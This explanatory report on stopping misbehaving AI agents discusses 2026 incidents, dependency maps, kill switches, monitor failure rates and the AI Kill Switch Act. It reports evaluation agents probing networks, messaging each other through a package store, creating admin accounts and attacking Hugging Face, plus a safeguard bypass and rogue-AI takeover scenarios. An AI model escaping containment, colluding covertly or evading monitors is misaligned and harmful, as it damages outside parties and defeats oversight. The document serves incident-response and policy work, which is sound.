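A developer can run a test instead of waiting for the next launch. Engineers can start a small number of agents on the same kind of task, in an environment with no outside connections, and look for attempts to escape or to contact others. They should count the clean runs or agents, meaning those with no such attempts, rather than the hours without one. If agents misbehaved in half of comparable runs before a repair, five clean runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time even if the repair had no effect.

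Small tests can miss rare behaviour. If n independent agents all behave properly, the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If 300 agents pass, for example, the rate could still be about 1%, or 200 agents in a batch of 20,000. The test also has to resemble the original conditions, because an agent that behaves well alone may join in the misbehaviour when it finds messages from others.

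Agents can also stop in one place and continue elsewhere. Axios reported that volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, and Fortune (2026) dates agents' edits on a teacher's chemistry wiki to between May and July. Someone watching only the German wiki could not have known whether the agents had stopped or were writing elsewhere. Activity can also be missing from the logs because monitoring has broken, so responders should create a harmless test event and check that it is recorded.

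### Copies the developer cannot switch off

OpenAI could shut down the research model because it controlled the machines running the model. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These measures would have had no effect on a stolen copy, but OpenAI has not reported that anyone stole the weights.

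Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop everyone from using the model by shutting down its own service. For example, Hugging Face ran its investigation on its own copy of GLM-5.2, so it could have continued even if the model's developer had closed its service that day. An attacker with a downloaded copy could have continued too. If 30% of the harm from a model comes through its developer's service and the rest from downloaded copies, shutting down the service stops at most 30% of the harm, and less if the service's users can download the model too.

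Stolen weights create the same difficulty, but the developer may not know about the theft. It can check for unusual reads of the files that hold the weights and for large transfers out of its network. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, which gives the developer a chance to detect the transfer. Finding no such transfer is weaker evidence if the thief could have spread it over weeks, or if somebody with permission to read the weights could have copied them onto a disk.

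*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, points out that people can use and modify open models without anyone monitoring them. It also warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. It says conventional tools such as firewalls are still essential but may not be enough.

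Even if responders can't recall the model, they can still try to stop a particular operation by asking hosting companies to close the machines it is using, having stolen credentials cancelled and helping victims fix their systems. Suppose an operation uses ten hosting companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of shutting down its part. If the harm is spread evenly and no part can replace another, the shutdowns would stop 90% of the harm on average. But if any surviving part can restart the rest, the operation ends only if all ten companies succeed, which has about a 35% chance of happening.

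Gruetzemacher considers the most extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, a definition taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. If control can still be regained, Gruetzemacher proposes targeting what a system needs to operate, including data centres, networks and power. The most severe measures could themselves do enormous damage, since hospitals and food supplies depend on the same infrastructure. If control can't be regained, Gruetzemacher argues, a response plan has little use, and governments and companies should work beforehand to prevent such a situation.

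For the costly cases, Gruetzemacher does not require responders to destroy every copy during containment, as long as none can operate freely. But a hostile system might leave dormant copies on many devices and start again once restrictions ease. A dormant copy produces no actions to count, so a lack of activity is especially poor evidence that the threat has ended. Responders would have to search the devices for stored weights and programs set to restart the system. After the restrictions ended, somebody would have to keep watching the machines large enough to run the model.

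## Keeping unrelated systems running

A wider shutdown is more likely to catch every copy of a misbehaving agent, but it also stops more unrelated work. Some work stops because it shares a credential with the agent, as the retailer's nineteen other agents do, and some because it depends on the same service. When OpenAI took its package store offline on 5 July, research jobs that had already installed their software could probably continue, but a job that started in the next five hours and needed a package would probably have failed at its first step.

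Several products can also depend on one model. On 17 July 2026 a mistaken billing requirement prevented people from selecting Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic incident* (2026), a record from the outage-tracking site Pingoru, lists four affected products: the Claude website, the interface for other companies' programs, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Anthropic applied a fix after 16 minutes and declared the incident over after 71. In the meantime people could probably switch to another model, but a program written to call Fable 5 may have stopped working unless its author had provided a substitute model.

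Automated processes can spread the disruption when they don't get a reply. Suppose one of the retailer's agents corrects the stock count every evening, and an ordering program reads the count at 10 p.m. If the agent is off, the program may wait indefinitely and order nothing, or it may use the previous day's count and order goods the retailer already has. Other programs retry failed requests. If each one makes three more attempts, the service receives four times its usual traffic just as staff are trying to restart it.

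### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map records what each piece of work needs in order to run, so that responders can see what else would stop if they switched something off. Large companies may need a diagram and software to keep it current, but a small one can use a table. Staff can make one in four steps:

1. List every agent, program, credential, tool, model and shared service.
2. Next to each, list everything that uses it, according to both the design documents and the activity logs.
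3. Note what each user does when it gets no reply, and how long its work can wait.
4. Check the entries by switching components off, one at a time, at a quiet hour.

The logs matter because people and agents use services in ways the designers did not plan. A map of OpenAI's package store based only on its intended purpose would have left out the agents using it to exchange messages.

Part of the retailer's map might look like this:

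| Component | What uses it | What happens if it stops | How long the work can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the payment company | All twenty agents | Agents stop at their next payment check | An hour |
| Refund tool | All twenty agents | Refunds queue, but other work continues | A day |
| Stock-correction agent | Ordering program | The program orders from the previous day's count | Until 10 p.m. |
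| AI model | All twenty agents and the website's chat assistant | Agents stop and customers get no answers | A few minutes |

During an incident, responders trace the harm back along every route that could be producing it. If an agent is sending false refunds, the requests pass from the agent through the refund tool, which uses a key to access the payment company. Blocking the agent, the tool or the key would stop new refunds. Responders then look up what else uses each component and block the one that would interrupt the least unrelated work. A retailer that doesn't know which agent is at fault would block the refund tool before the key, since the agents could continue with their other tasks.

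A thief with a copy of the key would bypass both the agents and the refund tool. If the retailer can't rule out a thief, it has to disable the key despite the extra disruption, because the key is the only component that both the agents and a thief would rely on to issue refunds.

### Hours lost in the twenty-agent example

Suppose the repair takes four hours, and each agent would otherwise spend all of that time on useful work, a quarter of it refunds. The agents check the payment account before every task and stop if they can't log in.

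| Measure | Hours lost by the other nineteen | Hours lost by the faulty agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the key that all twenty share | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Block the refund tool for all twenty | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Disable one agent's separate key | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Block the refund tool for one agent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Disabling the shared key disrupts the other nineteen agents for the four hours, which costs $3,040 at $40 an hour per agent. Either measure aimed at one agent has no disruption cost.

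Both of the least disruptive measures require the retailer to know which agent is at fault. Separate keys would also help identify it, because the payment company's records would show which key was used to send the refunds. Blocking only the refund tool preserves three-quarters of the faulty agent's work, but that work may not be worth preserving, because an agent that somebody has tricked into sending refunds might also accept false invoices from suppliers.

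Even with a shared key, the retailer can reduce the loss. If it changes the agents' software so that a failed login stops only refunds, disabling the key causes a total loss of 20 hours instead of 80. It can also replace the shared key with separate ones, one agent at a time. If each replacement takes 12 minutes, the first agent resumes after 12 minutes and the last after four hours, for a total loss of 42 hours. If the false refunds then start again, the retailer can identify the agent responsible by its key.

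### Milder measures than shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes five ways to restrict a model that is already in use: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, limiting its abilities or features, limiting what it can be used for, and shutting it down. Developers can combine these, for example by removing web browsing for most customers while keeping it for a few. The framework applies only where the developer still controls access to the model.

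Five measures short of shutdown are particularly useful to responders. Most come from that list or its advice on fallbacks, but blocking outbound traffic extends the list's limits on tools to the whole network.

| Measure | When it works best | What can continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Harm grows with the number of actions | All work, more slowly | A single action may do most of the damage |
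| Remove a tool | The harm requires that tool | Work that doesn't need the tool | The agent may find another way |
| Block outbound traffic | The harm affects outside systems | Work that stays inside the network | Harm inside the network continues |
| Return to an earlier model | A recent change caused the fault | Most work, perhaps less well | The earlier model may have the same fault |
| Move users to a substitute | Users can manage with a different model | Work that doesn't need the withdrawn model's special abilities | The substitute may be overloaded or equally harmful |

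If the retailer limits each agent to two refunds an hour, an agent that was sending five false ones can send at most two, so the stopping effect, s, is 60%. But if the other agents each normally send three genuine refunds an hour, a third of those have to wait. Those customers get their money late, which is still much better than not getting it until the agents are running again.

A rate limit on each agent would have had little effect in July. Even one outside action per agent per hour would have allowed about 700 actions an hour, more than four times the hourly average in the activity that Hugging Face recovered. An effective limit would have had to cover the whole run, and even that would have let through the few actions that exposed important credentials.

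Returning to an earlier model is quick if the developer has kept it ready, but earlier versions may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several previous versions when nobody knows whether going back would fix it.

Moving users to a substitute can disrupt people who never used the withdrawn model. Suppose a substitute can handle 1,250 requests a minute and normally receives 1,000. If the withdrawn model's users send it another 500 a minute, 250 of the 1,500 will fail. The substitute's original users will see one request in six fail, unless the developer gives them priority.

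Developers can also exempt customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a company limits requests from everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. In another, the company considers the same exemption but withdraws the model completely because attackers could break into the approved customers' accounts. OpenAI's agents did break into several outside accounts in July.

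Some companies now say they can stop agents more selectively. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software company MuleSoft sells a switch that it says can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. MuleSoft says the switch also blocks the agent's credentials, and that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, the switch can only block credentials that somebody has connected to it.

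OpenAI offers customers of its coding tool, Codex, a narrower control. A second model reviews actions that need special permission and either refers them to the user or blocks them, while the agent can continue with other work. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records of the July agents, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI is also building a way to stop its own evaluation runs automatically when on-call staff don't respond to an alert.

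Axios reports that Anthropic can stall a risky action while it alerts a person. This interrupts very little, but it works only if a monitor detects the action. In tests with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, Anthropic's monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A company that relied on stalling would also need a broader measure ready for the attacks its monitors miss.

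### What broad restrictions cost OpenAI

On 20 July OpenAI restricted far more than the evaluation that had caused the incident. It sharply reduced outside connections across its research environment, at first denying every workload there outbound network access. It also blocked access to the package store and later removed the store from that environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

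A blanket block has a large advantage over closing known routes because responders don't have to know which routes exist. Agents had already got around one repair to the package store, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that a narrower block would stop them.

The restrictions delayed OpenAI's research by weeks. The company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload before allowing it to resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, more than four weeks after the restrictions began, many workloads for its next planned model, Astra, had still not resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs also remained on hold, while smaller training and evaluations continued.

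OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Restrictions meant to make models safer can also slow safety research. Safety and alignment work was delayed because it too had to wait for the new, more secure environments, although OpenAI gave it priority.

The disruption does not seem to have affected customers. OpenAI reports that the agents' activity did not affect customers' data or the function or availability of its products, and the only disruption it describes from its own restrictions is to research. The most likely explanation is that customer services did not depend on the research network. If they had, the same restrictions could have interrupted many businesses.

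OpenAI's pause in September was shorter but also stopped work unrelated to the incident. After an agent in one training run reached the internet on 20 September, the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system for other gaps.

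Stopping only the run responsible would not have been enough, because other runs might have depended on the same flawed network controls. OpenAI's safety case (its argument, with evidence, that the training was safe) relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed, OpenAI had no sound basis for continuing similar work.

A milder measure could have contained this agent. OpenAI afterwards added blocks at two independent layers of the network, either of which would have prevented the access. The pause gave staff time to confirm that the blocks worked and to look for similar gaps. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, which meant giving up the work already done on that run.

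### A model withdrawn from every customer

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around some of the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, meant for selected security organisations.

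The order covered only some users, but Anthropic cut off every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Like the retailer, but on a far larger scale, Anthropic couldn't tell the users it had to cut off from those it could continue to serve.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure measures the model's reach, not how many people depended on it. Many may never have selected it, and Anthropic's other models remained available as substitutes. The company's statements give no figure for the work its customers lost. Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration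 across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Security companies had particular reason to object because such models can help defenders find and fix flaws.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected early withdrawals to cause relatively little disruption. Their examples were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours in 2016, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days in 2022. Neither had time to become part of many other products. Fable 5 also lasted three days, but Anthropic had released it into products that already had a very large audience. A developer can no longer assume that a new model has few users.

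It is doubtful that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that older and less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, anyone who wanted that help could have switched models, and the withdrawal did almost nothing to stop them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion. The government did not detail its concern in its letter, so officials may have been worried about more than the behaviour in the report.

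The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days offline. Some US organisations had begun to regain access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

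The June shutdown cut off Fable 5 for everyone, but the classifier that replaced it sends individual requests to Opus 4.8 instead. This still causes some disruption, because the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. But a programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 can usually continue, while one whose program depended entirely on Fable 5 may have had to rewrite it during the shutdown.

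### Shutting down networks or power

Researchers disagree about what governments should be prepared to switch off if an AI system escapes its developer's control and spreads across other people's machines. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses into three classes by the infrastructure they affect:

| Class | What responders would shut down | Expected damage to others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular systems, up to a single data centre | Limited |
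| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the internet | Severe, including possible failures in supply chains |
| 2 | Essential infrastructure such as power, over wide areas | Catastrophic, affecting medicine, food and water for billions of people |

OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 would probably fall in class 0, since the company could stop its own agents without interrupting public infrastructure. Gruetzemacher would accept class 2 damage only if the alternative were worse, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. The decision would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers for these measures because a false alarm would be a catastrophe, but allows them where the AI system might already have left people unable to respond.

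As a guide, Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the incident has caused about as much damage as the measures would. This is hard to apply because past damage can be a poor predictor of future damage. A system might be about to cause much more harm than it has so far, or it might be almost finished after causing enormous harm.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) questions whether the most extreme measures would work. The paper examines a worldwide internet shutdown and nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground. It assumes an AI system that threatens governments and human survival, so its objections apply even when the stakes are highest.

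Shutting down the internet would be difficult because nobody controls the whole network. One option is to disable the central directory that helps computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them based in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep much of the internet working for about a day, after which most people could no longer reach websites by name. A capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown might disrupt people far more than the system.

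Cutting physical internet connections would affect both people and AI systems. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. The shutdown might slow the responsible AI system's spread, but it would not remove existing copies, and responders would have to find them without the internet.

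The objections to the nuclear option are even stronger. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might protect many of the computers inside, while the damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight the system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

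Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, replies that a complete internet shutdown isn't necessary because partial disruption could still limit what the system can do. Gruetzemacher accepts that the system would probably keep spreading. The disagreement depends largely on how much a partial shutdown would achieve. It could achieve a lot if copies of the system need fast, constant contact with one another, but it would mainly hurt everyone else if each copy can work alone for weeks.

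Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both see more promise in local measures when responders know where the system is running. Vermeer would rather cut power to a particular group of data centres, or to a region, than use a nuclear pulse. Gruetzemacher warns that responders may not be able to identify the machines involved, and might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Whether a hospital keeps its power could therefore depend on how well investigators have already traced the system.

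Gruetzemacher also wants governments to reduce the damage a shutdown would cause by preparing backup power and more secure supplies of food and medicine. Leaders would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown. These preparations would also make a mistaken shutdown less deadly, so even people who doubt the extreme scenarios have reason to support them.

There is little evidence about how officials would decide in practice. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in developers' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. They had to recommend a course of action to the president, and one of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack.

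## Deciding whether to stop before the evidence is complete

Waiting for a full investigation lets the harm continue, but pausing the suspected system first interrupts other people's work, and the system may turn out to be unrelated to the incident. To choose, responders can consider the harm per hour (h), how confident they are that the system is responsible (p), how much stopping it would reduce the harm (s), and how much disruption stopping it would cause (c).

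Suppose responders pause a system for an hour. There is a probability p that it is the source, and if it is, the pause prevents a share s of the harm. On average the pause therefore prevents p × s × h, and it costs c. Responders should stop the system now if

p × s × h > c

For example, responders might think there is a 30% chance that an evaluation is the source, that pausing it would prevent 80% of the harm if it is, and that the harm amounts to $500,000 an hour. Pausing the evaluation would then prevent an average of $120,000 of harm an hour (0.3 × 0.8 × $500,000). If the pause costs $10,000 an hour, it is clearly worthwhile, even though the evaluation is probably not the source. If the suspected system is instead a product whose outage costs $2 million an hour, responders should leave it running.

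The lowest p that justifies a stop is c / (s × h). This is 2.5% for the evaluation and 500% for the product, so withdrawing the product would be a mistake even if responders were certain it was the source. More work on attribution can't change that, and they would do better to look for a cheaper measure. Suppose removing one tool from the product would prevent 60% of the harm and cost customers $50,000 an hour. At the same 30% confidence, the expected harm prevented would be $90,000 an hour, so responders should remove the tool at once.

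Responders can make this calculation without knowing how long the investigation will take, because the harm a pause prevents and the disruption it causes both grow with each hour it lasts. They need to repeat the calculation whenever new evidence changes p, and end the pause if p falls far enough.

### Limits of the rule

Some costs of pausing are one-time. If restarting the evaluation would cost $300,000 in lost progress, a pause that saves a net $110,000 an hour is worthwhile only if the harm would otherwise have lasted more than about 2.7 hours.

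An hourly figure can also leave out irreversible harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that agents will steal a signing key, causing $100 million of damage. This adds $1 million to h, and the pause now prevents $360,000 of harm an hour instead of $120,000. Deaths are much harder to price, and responders may reasonably stop a system that threatens lives even when the calculation doesn't justify it.

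In the original example, taking five minutes to copy an agent's memory before stopping it would cost about $10,000. That may be worth spending for evidence that identifies other agents, but not if the agent were about to steal the signing key.

The calculation's greatest weakness is that p, s and h are often guesses, so responders should try it with the lowest and highest values they find believable. If p could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, s from 50% to 90%, and h from $50,000 to $2 million, the pause prevents between $2,500 and $900,000 of harm an hour. The whole range is below $2 million, so the decision to leave the product running holds for all of these values. Pausing the evaluation would be a mistake only near the bottom of the range.

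The rule also depends on the decision-maker giving everyone's losses equal weight. In July, OpenAI would have borne the loss from pausing its evaluation, while most of the harm fell on Hugging Face. A developer that counted only its own losses would set h far too low.

### The decision of 27 June 2026

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research network, meaning that a program was checking many machines for services that accept connections. OpenAI reports that responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

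Responders had therefore identified the evaluation, and p was close to 100%, but h was uncertain. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, but the activity had an obvious innocent explanation because ExploitGym is a hacking test. Anyone who assumed the activity would stay inside the research network would have expected little harm.

| Fact | When OpenAI's staff learned of it |
|---|---|
| An agent had used a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Late May, but the team that saw this may not have told the on-call staff |
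| ExploitGym agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network | 27 June |
| Agents had gained administrator control of the store on the evening of 26 June | 5 July |
| Agents had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July |

Judging the advice by the attack on Hugging Face would be unfair, because the attack began two weeks later. It is less clear whether the same is true of the administrator control. Agents had created two administrator accounts by 20:37 UTC on 26 June, so a check of the store's accounts the next day might have revealed them.

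Even without that check, staff had good reason to pause the run. Suppose p was 95%, s was 80% and the pause would have cost $10,000 an hour. Pausing was worthwhile if the expected harm exceeded about $13,000 an hour. If an attack on an outside company would cause $10 million of damage, a one-in-760 chance of that attack each hour would have been enough to justify the pause. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were already communicating and moving through its network, so it was risky to assume that the remaining barriers would stop them.

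It is less clear that a pause would have prevented the July attack, because the administrator accounts would have stayed usable until someone found them. The pause in early July did not prevent it, and one in June would have helped only if responders had used it to find out why the agents were looking for a way out.

OpenAI judged its own response slightly differently in two documents published the same day. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should" have. Neither document singles out the 27 June decision. METR and Redwood Research investigated events from 26 June onwards, but they studied the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI is reviewing its staff's response itself.

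### The 30-minute rule

In June, the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. By August, OpenAI had changed that default. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule applies only to the most severe alerts. The underlying monitoring covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by Astra models.

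The 30 minutes for pausing an agent begin when the system pages the responders. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something, so an agent could continue for about an hour after the monitors find it before anyone has to pause it. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. An hour's delay would have allowed some of that damage but probably not most of it.

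The rule's effect depends largely on what OpenAI counts as a false alert. The port sweep on 27 June was real, and responders correctly identified its source, but a responder today could still dismiss a similar alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test. The rule would prevent a repeat of that decision only if staff had to show that the agents had stayed within their permitted limits.

Half an hour may also be the wrong time limit. For severe alerts as a group, p is the share that are genuine. On the evaluation's figures, pausing immediately is better than waiting if more than one alert in 40 is genuine. If fewer are, it is better to let reviewers dismiss the false ones before stopping anything. A single time limit therefore probably won't suit both a small evaluation and a service that many people use.

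OpenAI has not published what share of its severe alerts are genuine. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company has given no figures on how many false alerts have led to stops. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rule is too cautious or not cautious enough. OpenAI sets its first detectors to catch as many cases as possible and accepts extra false alarms, which later checks are meant to remove. The company estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored, and some of that extra computing goes toward reducing needless pauses.

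Repeated false alarms may also make staff quick to dismiss later alerts, particularly if researchers complain about the interruptions. A company can reduce this problem by designing pauses so that a mistaken one delays a researcher by a few minutes instead of a day.

OpenAI already pauses sessions before confirming a problem in one setting where a mistaken pause does little harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for a model that employees used on long tasks. The monitor pauses the session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false. The user is in a good position to judge because they set the task, but they might also be too eager to continue.

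OpenAI recommended a similar order for training runs in guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September. The proposed system would alert an on-call person and automatically pause the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI eventually wants to shut systems down without human involvement in severe cases. Staff would still need to check that the stop worked, since the automatic stop they expected on 20 September did not happen.

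Other organisations have published less about when they would stop a system. Axios compares OpenAI's rule with Anthropic's approach, which concentrates on testing whether monitors can detect sabotage, but describes no similar time limit at Anthropic. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a hacking evaluation of an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The incident shows that responders can stop a hacking evaluation before completing an investigation, although one case cannot establish that the institute would always act so fast.

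### Who may order a stop

On-call staff can act fastest, but they may not know what harm a stop would cause, or may fear blame for a mistaken one. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it, and who decides on wider measures such as isolating systems.

It makes sense to let more people stop a run than restart it. In the running example, an unnecessary one-hour pause costs $10,000, but a premature restart exposes outsiders to $500,000 of harm an hour if the evaluation was the source. A company could let on-call staff order any stop that costs less than a set amount, such as $50,000 an hour, and require an executive's approval above that. It would also need a rule for when the executive doesn't answer, because the harm continues in the meantime.

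Executives are better placed to decide whether to pause many teams or withdraw a product. They can weigh customers' losses against harm to outsiders, but they are also responsible for release dates and revenue. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Both can improve the rules before an incident and question decisions afterwards, but neither is likely to meet within 30 minutes.

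Customers can stop their own agents without waiting for the developer. The retailer, for example, can disable its payment key within seconds, but it cannot stop other customers' agents or the developer's internal runs. Only the developer could have ended the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments can compel a company to act, as the US government did in June over Fable 5, although no agent was causing harm in that case. Congress is considering a bill that would create a power specifically for incidents in which an AI system is out of control.

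### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. But the sponsor's copy of the text is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August.

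The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill applies to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

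Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all or some of its users, and shut it down. DHS could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

- an AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
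- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only the second of these requires serious harm. The last, read literally, could include an agent that sent forty false refunds, if it ran on a large enough model.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define structured testing. After the July attack, DHS could have argued that the exclusion ended when the agents left their controlled environment, and OpenAI could have replied that the agents were still taking a test. The answer would matter well beyond that case, because 18 of the 22 known incidents in Bouke's audit took place during evaluations or internal tests.

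The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance and report to Congress.

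The bill lets officials give an order to "the covered entity at issue" once they determine that an incident has occurred. That phrase implies a link between the incident and a particular company, but the bill sets no standard of proof for the link. It also does not explicitly require officials to identify the responsible system, including which model, run or agents were involved. They would need that information for a narrow order but not for a company-wide one, so weak attribution could lead to a broader shutdown.

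The bill's protections against disruption are also weak. When DHS writes the general rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. But an individual order only has to be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy". Officials do not have to estimate what else the order would stop, although the company must tell users how it might affect them.

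A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. If a mistaken order caused an outage costing $2 million an hour, five days of waiting would cost $240 million. The maximum penalty for defying the order is $20 million a day, or $100 million over five days, so a company that bore the full loss might find it cheaper to defy the order and pay the penalty. But DHS could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

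### For and against the bill

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority to shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm. His office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him arguing that models are already hacking other companies. Five advocacy organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, gave statements of support, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), points out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would face criminal charges, and calls for mandatory standards for developing the most advanced models.

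The case for a legal duty is strongest where a developer would gain by waiting. A government order, or the threat of one, can make the developer take account of other people's losses. A requirement to build and maintain a shutdown capability would also help in incidents where no official gives an order.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the government would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. It also reports concern that models might eventually bypass a kill switch. The bill's audits and penalties partly answer the first objection, but DHS would still need the company's records to learn which system to stop. The bill offers little against a model that someone has already copied or downloaded.

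Acting quickly enough would also be difficult. DHS could use its emergency power only after determining that an incident had already occurred, although the opinion piece describes the bill as a response to an imminent or catastrophic event. In July, DHS would have had no company to give an order to until OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on the 20th, and by then OpenAI was already stopping the evaluation.

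### Reporting an incident that nobody has traced

A duty to report can bring in help before anyone is ready to order a shutdown. Existing laws and proposals set very different deadlines.

| Law or bill | Status | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents |
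| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Seven days |

An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced separately. Under the bill, developers would report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

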